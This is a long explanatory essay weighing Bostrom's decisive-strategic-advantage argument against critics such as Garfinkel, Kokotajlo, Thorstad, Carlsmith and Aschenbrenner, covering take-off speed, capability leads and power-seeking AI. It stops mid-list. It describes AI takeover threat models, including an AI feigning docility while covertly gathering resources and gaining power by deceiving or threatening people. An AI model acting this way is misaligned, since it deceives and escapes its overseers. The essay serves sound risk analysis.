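# Could a single AI gain a decisive strategic advantage? Bostrom, Carlsmith and their critics

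## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why did Bostrom think one AI could gain it?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and warned that one "may become unstoppably powerful". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that once an AI reaches roughly human level, it might improve so quickly that the project developing it gets far ahead of every rival. That project, or the AI itself, could then dictate the future.

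Many people who worry about AI reject parts of this argument. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, criticised the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that humanity could permanently lose power without any single winner.

### Who would hold the advantage

Whoever has a decisive strategic advantage could use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that nothing else can effectively challenge. The holder may also choose not to use the advantage, in which case no singleton need form. A singleton could be a world government, whether democratic or tyrannical, a dominant AI, or even a set of global norms with its own means of enforcement. An outcome is called unipolar if one agent dominates and multipolar if several agents hold comparable power.

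A company, a state or a machine could hold a decisive strategic advantage, and these cases are easily confused. Bostrom separates the team that builds a system from the people who decide whether and how to build it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to American voters. An AI, however, might answer to nobody. Bostrom writes that a project that controlled the first superintelligence "would probably have a decisive strategic advantage", but that the system itself would hold the power most directly and might assert itself against its makers as well as everyone else.

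That distinction now divides experts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups, two of which largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. Under the "dominance doctrine", experts expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and so overpower all rivals. Under the "extinction doctrine", they expect humans to lose control of it. Politicians and company heads who talk about winning an AI race usually have the first outcome in mind, whereas Bostrom worried most about the second.

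An AI could also be extremely capable without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace pointed out that copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity while different parties across society controlled different copies. The AI would then not be a single strategic actor. Grace thought that control of new technology was usually spread out in this way.

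### How fast a take-off could be

Bostrom uses "take-off" to mean the transition from an AI about as capable as one human adult to "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties and train experts. A moderate one lasts months or years, so governments could use their existing institutions but not build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and could end before anyone notices anything unusual. Later writers use the word more loosely, for any transition from one level of frontier capability to a much higher and riskier one.

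To judge which is likely, Bostrom uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom concedes that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities, but it helps to organise the question. Optimization power comes from the project's staff, the outside world, and the system itself. At first the system contributes little. The "crossover" is the point at which it contributes more than the other two sources combined. Beyond that point, every gain in capability also adds to the effort producing the next gain.

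Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant, k, this feedback gives dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

In the second case, outside effort is a constant c, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, I. Before the system can help, dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical rate of improvement from hardware and software combined. Once the system's own effort counts, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and capability becomes infinite at 18 months. In reality, the assumptions would fail before then, as the system neared physical limits.

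Bostrom offers both cases only as illustrations, and their results depend heavily on what he assumes about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the intelligence of a system that does all its own improvement grows only at a constant rate.

The case for speed therefore depends on recalcitrance being low around human level, and Bostrom gives several reasons to think it will be. A project whose program ran on a personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. An AI with the comprehension of a ten-year-old and a machine's reading speed could read the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Progress might also depend on a single missing insight, and finding it would take an AI from below human level to far above it. Meanwhile, anything that looked promising would attract a lot of money and talent. As evidence against a fast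 take-off, Bostrom notes that so large a change has never happened in so short a time. He concludes that a fast or moderate take-off seems more likely, but that he cannot rule out a slow one.

In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Grace rewrote the chapter as ten numbered steps and said she did not think the argument held. She thought the most controversial step was the claim that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or bring the crossover close. She gave the example of Google. If its engineers made search 10% faster, and staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time and make its next improvement 1.0005 times faster. A project has to supply a very large share of its own inputs before this feedback speeds it up much. Grace also looked at renewable energy, where government funding had jumped around 1980,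 and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of technical progress.

A reader in the same discussion asked why an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Later developments have supported this objection. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public web long before those models could do a skilled professional's work, so most of the easy gains from that text came before the stage at which they were supposed to matter.

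### Why a lead of months might be enough

Speed matters because rivals tend to reach a new technology months or years apart. Bostrom estimated the gap between the first and second superpowers to get each of six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century. He put the gap at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a human, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads.

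A typical lag, then, is longer than a fast take-off and shorter than a slow one. If the take-off lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. A moderate take-off could produce either outcome.

But two projects can be in take-off at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom imagines a one-year take-off in which an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader starts six months ahead. When it finishes, the follower is still three months short of its own crossover. The follower is no further behind in time, but the gap in capability has become enormous because only the leader has been through the period of fastest growth. This is probably the most important step in the argument,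 since it means that a single winner requires growth to accelerate sharply towards the end of take-off, but does not require a take-off lasting only days. The idea is still current. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

A project's lead can shrink if followers copy its work, spies steal it, or a government breaks up or seizes a company that gets too far ahead. Bostrom expected states to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to a take-off, though he allowed that they might fail to see it coming. He also thought an AI would leak less information than a human organisation does. Its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

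Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the economics in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them, and because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Another participant replied that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force. He did agree with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could confer a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.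 He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone will gain a huge, sudden lead.

### What the lead would buy

Intelligence is not obviously the same as power, so Bostrom has to explain how an AI would turn one into the other. He lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8* (2014) that an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Intelligence amplification is special because an AI that is good enough at it can acquire the other five.

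Bostrom's takeover scenario has four stages. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that can do some of the work of improving itself but still relies heavily on human help. In the second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and its capability rises rapidly. In the third, it prepares covertly, perhaps by pretending to be docile while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy, so it pursues its goals openly and removes or ignores any remaining opposition. Bostrom warns against fixating on the details, since a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human can. That is fair, but it makes the scenario hard to test, because an objection to any one route doesn't refute the general claim.

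Bostrom reasons that a slight edge in intelligence gave humans dominion over other animals, so a much larger edge should give a machine dominion over humans. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis suggested that an elephant and a mouse may be the better comparison.

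### From advantage to singleton

The nearest precedent suggests that the holder of such an advantage would not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and Bostrom writes that it "may have had, or been in a position to achieve" a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin, who could see that the other members would outvote him, refused, and an arms race followed.

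Bostrom thinks several things that restrain a human government might not restrain an AI:

- People and states get diminishing returns from most resources. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI might value each further gain as much as the last, and take the bet.
- Humans often follow moral rules or settle for good enough, where an artificial agent might simply maximise.
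- Revolutions seldom deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people hesitate. A superintelligence might see more clearly how things would turn out.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five. An AI that is one unified agent has no such problem.

Conquest by nuclear war would also have been horrific, even for the winner. A country would be much more tempted by conquest if it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone.

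All of this assumes that the American monopoly was worth something, which readers disputed in the comments under Grace's post. Joshua Fox argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its small stock of weapons. A commenter called Lumifer found this unlikely, because the Soviet Union had good air defences and had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Lumifer added that losing a few cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace found Fox's scenario plausible but noted that the United States was a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside it could easily have taken control that way.

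If Lumifer is right, the United States never had a real decisive strategic advantage, so we can learn little from its restraint about what a holder of one would do. Its four-year monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever built would not have been enough, which should make one more cautious about what a lead of a few months in AI could achieve. Fox's other precedent was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Critics pointed to disease and to the many local rebels who joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting years later, answered that an AI would recruit local allies too.

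### How firmly Bostrom held the conclusion

Bostrom's argument in 2014 was conditional. He argued that if machines reached human level, if the take-off were then fast, or moderate with a steep finish, and if rivals did not catch up or step in, the leader would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He treated whether the leader would then form a singleton as a separate question, and claimed only that various considerations made this more likely. He also gave multipolar outcomes their own chapter. In the book's preface he admitted that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but added that he thought the alternatives in the literature were substantially worse.

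His more recent work treats the number of winners partly as a matter of policy. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed that companies open to shareholders worldwide should develop artificial general intelligence under government rules. The paper still refers to a potential intelligence explosion and lists "extreme concentrations of power" among the special dangers. In one version of the model, governments help a single company gain a big lead through subsidies, curbs on its competitors' access to chips and a waiver of antitrust law. In the other, which is closer to the present situation, competition among several companies limits what any one of them can do, including its ability to hold back a harmful product that a rival would willingly sell. Bostrom described the overall model as "basically the status quo" and did not claim very high conviction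 in it. He remained agnostic about whether one company or several would be better.

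## Could one AI project get far enough ahead of the rest?

For one project to leave all the others behind, as Bostrom expected, its AI has to improve suddenly, or at least much faster than its rivals' AI. In the conference talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that the standard disaster story starts with a massive jump in a single system's capabilities. He thought it "really not clear" that anyone should expect such a jump. He regarded this as a gap in the published arguments rather than a refutation, and he still rated AI safety above most other fields to work in.

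### The brain in a box

Garfinkel gave a fuller version in an interview, which Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He criticised a scenario he called the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays had made much the same case as Bostrom's book. In this scenario, AI has little effect on the world for years. Then, within a month or even a day, someone has a single system about as good as a person at most mental tasks, and the intelligence explosion starts from there.

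Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes two jumps in the scenario. "Sudden emergence" is the jump from unimportant systems to general AI, and the "explosive aftermath" is the jump from general AI to something far beyond it. People who talk about a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean. Bostrom argued at length for the second jump, but Garfinkel could not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that directly weighed the first against a smoother path.

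On the path he called "smooth expansion", AI systems take over more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it already does most things much better than people, and many other very capable systems exist alongside it.

Bostrom's crossover is the point at which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Howie Lempel, interviewing Garfinkel, suggested that the dangerous feedback might begin when one AI outweighs all other AI combined. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might extend its lead, but replied that it could reach that position only if a big jump had already happened. If progress is smooth, many systems controlled by many groups share the work of improving AI, and anyone who wants to dominate the rest of civilization has to beat opponents with advanced AI of their own.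 An intelligence explosion could still follow, but several projects would probably advance together.

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he put the chance of a really large jump of the classic kind below 10%, a number he called "somewhat made up". He thought there was at least a one in three chance that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster. If it did, he put the chance that the transition would take two years or less below 5%.

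His main evidence was that technology usually improves piece by piece. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports him, finding that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. It also concluded that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. But people disagree about how rare such jumps are. In *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commenter who had looked at a sample of 50 technologies found big discontinuities much more often than the 5% others in the discussion had assumed.

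### What defenders of the classic argument reply

Søren Elverlin (2020), in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Elverlin also thought Garfinkel had dodged Lempel's question about why narrow AI that was good at programming AI would not quickly produce general AI. Garfinkel had answered that applied science consists of many different tasks, such as those involved in making chips, so there would be no single year in which science became automated. That answer is good for science in general but weaker for AI research, because much of AI research is programming.

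Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, argued that progress can be continuous and still extremely fast. On this reading, Bostrom was right that an AI at human level in every relevant respect would be enough for rapid growth, and the remaining dispute is about what happens before then. If weaker AI already speeds up research a little, progress accelerates earlier and more gradually, and human-level AI arrives sooner than in Bostrom's version.

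Events have so far fitted Martin's description well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. The increase was very fast, but it didn't happen in one overnight leap. Garfinkel seems to have been right that progress would be smooth, though it has given people less time than "smooth" suggests.

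In the best reply to him, *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) concedes all this but expects a more powerful kind of AI to replace large language models. He thinks this AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* imagines millions of person-years for the same gap. If Byrnes is right, the take-off would be sharp and confined to one place, even if the AI did nothing to improve itself, and we could infer little about it from the smooth progress of language models.

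But a weaker version of the new method would probably come first, and developers could combine it with the language models they already have. Evolution built the human brain through many small changes that were each useful, which suggests that partial versions of its design can work too. The inventor in Byrnes's scenario would also have to overtake all the very capable language models that already existed. The scenario is possible, but it rests on a guess about a technology nobody has built.

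### Kokotajlo's argument from a slow take-off

A single project might win without a sudden jump in capability. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Paul Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

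He argued, roughly, that at several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years before. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have beaten everyone in 1910 combined. No state could do this in practice, because none ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he argued, the equivalent lead shrinks to between four months and three years, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

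Critics usually answer that one project cannot out-invent the rest of the world combined, but Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't have to. If every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, the project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, even though the others together discover far more. Secrets do leak, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. A project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since the AI company DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company covered the losses.

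One weakness is that the 30-year figure is based on great powers, which were already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, and would have to double in size almost 17 times to match the whole. The time-travelling German army would also have struggled to find enough fuel in 1910.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) described a more basic mistake, which he said none of the commenters had caught. He explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 100 secret ones, which put it a year ahead of its rivals. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader little more than a month ahead. Faster progress therefore shortens the lead a project needs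 and the lead it already has by the same factor.

He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The first car gains a little more distance, while its lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through a take-off ten times faster than today would be about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

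Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely to the extent that many actors share in the take-off. But he thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over its government instead of fighting it. So a project's share of world progress now looks more important than how many months ahead it is.

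### Whether growth would be explosive

In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the other half of the classic argument, the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad gave five reasons to think its growth assumptions are too ambitious, and argued that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers had properly supported them. One reason is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Another is that a single slow step, such as building chip factories, can hold up a process even after AI has sped up everything else.

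Under Bostrom's own equation, if an AI does all the work of improving itself and recalcitrance rises at all with its intelligence, even much less than proportionally, each doubling of intelligence takes longer than the one before. A follower a fixed number of months behind therefore gets closer and closer to the leader in relative terms. Thorstad's first reason is, in effect, that recalcitrance probably does rise.

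The answer may differ between hardware and software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite other researchers for the view that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. But they allow that better algorithms might escape this limit, because each AI could design more efficient algorithms for the next. They say a key uncertainty is whether those gains would also soon diminish. They also note that Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson have published a reply to Thorstad. Thorstad's argument makes unlimited acceleration hard to believe in, but it is a weaker objection to a burst of a year or two, which might be all a leading project needed.

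### Ahead of whom?

AI that could defeat all of today's armies might still not defeat a rival with nearly the same AI. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no level of capability that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it. For example, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who want their country to race for artificial general intelligence overlook this and imagine that such a level exists.

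They add that a rival can steal the leader's model as well as work harder. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means stopping the best-resourced state spies. Reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres, or even hit them with missiles. A visible lead might therefore be dangerous, and a project could lose it before it became decisive.

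### How much a lead of months is worth

People who agree about the length of a lead can disagree about its importance if they expect capability to grow at different rates. If capability doubles every T months and the follower takes the same path L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T).

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
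| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The middle row uses METR's estimate from November 2026 that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the follower's models could do 27-hour tasks, a leader six months ahead would have models that could do tasks of about 86 hours.

The formula assumes that both projects double at the same speed. If the leader sped up to one doubling a month while the follower still took 3.6 months to double, the gap would widen by another factor of 20 within six months. Bostrom had this situation in mind when he argued that a short lead could grow into a huge gap.

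Task length does not measure power directly, however. METR uses mostly software tasks and counts a model as capable of a task length if it succeeds half the time, which is far too unreliable for planning a coup or a first strike. A model that handles tasks three times as long as its rival can does not have three times the weapons or money. It might be barely more useful in one contest and win another outright, if the longer tasks include something like breaking into a well-defended network. Power also depends on how many copies a project can run, which depends on its chips. The table can therefore show how quickly a gap opens, but not how large a gap would be decisive.

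### How large a lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to answer this question in a 2024 essay by looking at the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but, by Aschenbrenner's reckoning, weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If it does, a lead of two or three years would be worth about as much as the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

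The war does show that a 20- or 30-year lead in technology can be overwhelming on a battlefield. But the coalition had spent those decades building the weapons and training people to use them, and a project with better designs would still have to manufacture its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Building that many could take years if robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories would solve this problem too, though he says their effect on the wider economy could take up to a decade.

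Winning battles easily also falls short of complete world domination. The coalition had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power. Ten years later the United States invaded Afghanistan with an even larger technological advantage, but twenty years after that the Taliban were back in government.

Above all, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could neutralise even those, by locating submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile. Nearly all of this would need to work the first time, since a few surviving submarines could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. We can't learn from the Gulf War whether that is possible, so a lead equivalent to 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress looks more like a minimum than a safe estimate against a nuclear power.

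### The leads of late 2026

No AI project has a publicly visible lead close to that large. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Epoch AI (November 2026), in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, gave it a record score of 174, up from the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equaled roughly four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week, until November 17, when Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

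OpenAI must have had its model nearly ready, since it did not do four months of research in that week. The brief lead therefore reflects release dates more than research. The tie may also be less exact than it looks. When Epoch AI graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, OpenAI's scored 17 percentage points lower.

Chinese developers are further behind. Their best models trail the leading American ones by some months, and the gap in computing power is larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the main cause, a shortage of advanced chips, affects all Chinese developers. Many of them rent computing power abroad, which an American rule has restricted since November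 19. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases, to a year or more. Stealing an American model would help a Chinese developer less than it would help another American company, because the stolen model still needs chips to run on.

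All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. This resembles the hoarding in Kokotajlo's original argument, except that at least two companies are doing it, and outsiders can't tell which of them is ahead. The leaders could also be further ahead of everyone else than they appear. If their internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, a developer six months behind the public frontier would be nine months behind the internal one. At METR's doubling time, that would raise the gap in task length from 3.2 times to 5.7 times, unless the follower also had a stronger unreleased model.

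## Could AIs disempower humanity without any one of them winning?

Bostrom's argument fails if no project can get far enough ahead of the rest, but Joe Carlsmith's can still succeed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI is to take power permanently from nearly all humans by 2070. He included cases in which one AI does this and cases in which many do, even while competing with each other.

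Carlsmith's argument is about "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could gain from having power over people. He worries about misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with such a system's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. He expects this because power is useful for almost any objective.

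He set out six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
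| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave a 13.5% chance to AI failures costing a trillion dollars, 5.4% to disempowerment and 5.1% to catastrophe. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale is far less severe than humanity losing control of the future. He expected the world to avoid disempowerment in 60% of the cases where such failures occurred.

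Carlsmith admits that these numbers are unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In a talk in March 2022, he said that he had become more worried, especially about the second to fifth premises, and that his total was now above 10%. Raising each of those four probabilities by less than a fifth of its value, for example from 40% to about 47%, would be enough to bring the total above 10%. He also suspected that having so many premises pushed the answer down, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain.

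Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise now looks much too low, given how far AI has come since 2021. Treating that premise as certain and leaving the others unchanged raises his original total to 7.9%.

### Why Carlsmith doesn't need a single winner

Carlsmith thinks AI could threaten humanity without a sudden take-off, or one that leaves a single system in charge, though he thinks either would make things more dangerous. He notes that people often assume one of these is necessary. His main example is the relationship between humans and chimpanzees. No person or institution rules the world, and humans compete with each other all the time, but chimpanzees still have almost no influence over what happens to them.

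Carlsmith thinks that, however the take-off went, the human position would be "tenuous", though not necessarily lost, under two conditions. Basically all of the most capable APS systems would have to be seeking power in misaligned ways, and those systems would have to drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. If only some of the best systems were misaligned, people could use the others to defend themselves. If all of them were misaligned but people still ran the economy, people could probably withhold what the systems needed.

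Carlsmith points out two limits of the chimpanzee comparison. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI and what to let it do. The comparison shows that a group can lose power without losing it to anyone in particular, but not how likely that is.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to show how misaligned systems might come to run most of the economy. Scientists breed chimpanzees far cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for useful work. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, cure cancer and win elections for their clients, but they have no wish to help anyone and would seize power if that got them more food. Many people would use them anyway. Anyone who refused would lose out to competitors who used them,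 and the chimpanzees would gain influence with every job. They might not have to deceive anybody, since some clients would know the risk and accept it.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in the abstract of a 2025 paper (reproduced in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*) that people could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI, simply because machines become more competitive than humans at almost everything society needs done. Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate would not include this scenario, because his fourth premise requires misaligned power-seeking.

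### From seeking power to having it

An AI that seeks power may not get it. Carlsmith stresses that an APS system might beat the best individual humans at some tasks and still be weaker than a large organisation with good technology, including AI of its own. He also warns against confusing an AI that is "better than human" with one that is "arbitrarily capable".

An AI would have difficulty acting in secret, because governments, banks and computing providers watch for suspicious activity, and large-scale research or manufacturing is hard to hide. More computing power would let an AI run more copies of itself, but other users will want the same chips, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. How much money an AI could make depends on where it starts and who it competes with.

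The AI would also need to act in the physical world. Automated factories and vehicles are easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers, so its opportunities depend on how much people have already automated. Where it still needs human labor, it has to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people. Humans with their own AI tools would oppose it, and perhaps so would other misaligned AIs competing for the same things. It might have a large advantage if copies of the same system can coordinate much better than any group of humans.

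Carlsmith thinks these factors matter in roughly the same way whether there is one dominant AI or many. But some of them seem weaker when there are many AIs. A lone system plotting against everyone has to hide and has to find its own resources. Thousands of systems doing profitable work would get computing power, money and access openly from the people who employ them. By the time anyone wanted to take these back, doing so might be very expensive.

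### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review his report. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote his essay on decisive military leads three years later. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) thought misaligned AI would be much easier to correct than Carlsmith believed, because it would appear in a world already full of other advanced AI.

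Aschenbrenner described society as "a collection of depraved agents" who restrain each other by competing. In his view, China is a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and it probably seeks power. Amazon is powerful too, and its goals differ from humanity's. But other states restrain China, and laws and markets more or less direct Amazon towards things people want. He expected the same to happen with AI, unless one system suddenly jumped ahead of all the others.

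In replies written into the review, Carlsmith said this missed his main concern. AIs that keep each other in check help humans only if humans can still compete with them. He imagined a world of very powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could defeat the rest. Humans would still be unable to compete with any of them, and the AIs' pursuit of clicks would shape the future.

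I think Carlsmith is right about this, or at least that Aschenbrenner's examples don't answer it.

Amazon, China and the organisations that restrain them consist of people and depend on human workers, customers and soldiers. Some humans keep power whichever of these groups wins a contest, but a contest between AIs could leave no humans in power.

Aschenbrenner also made three more specific points:

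- **Cyber defence.** He thought a rogue AI would have to hack its way to power, and that specialised defensive AIs would stop it. It should also be easy to tell one AI to fight another, as the American and Chinese militaries surely would. Carlsmith replied that attackers might keep the advantage, and that an AI can also gain power by persuading people or trading with them. The AI sent to fight might be misaligned too, and its owners would be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy so that it won.
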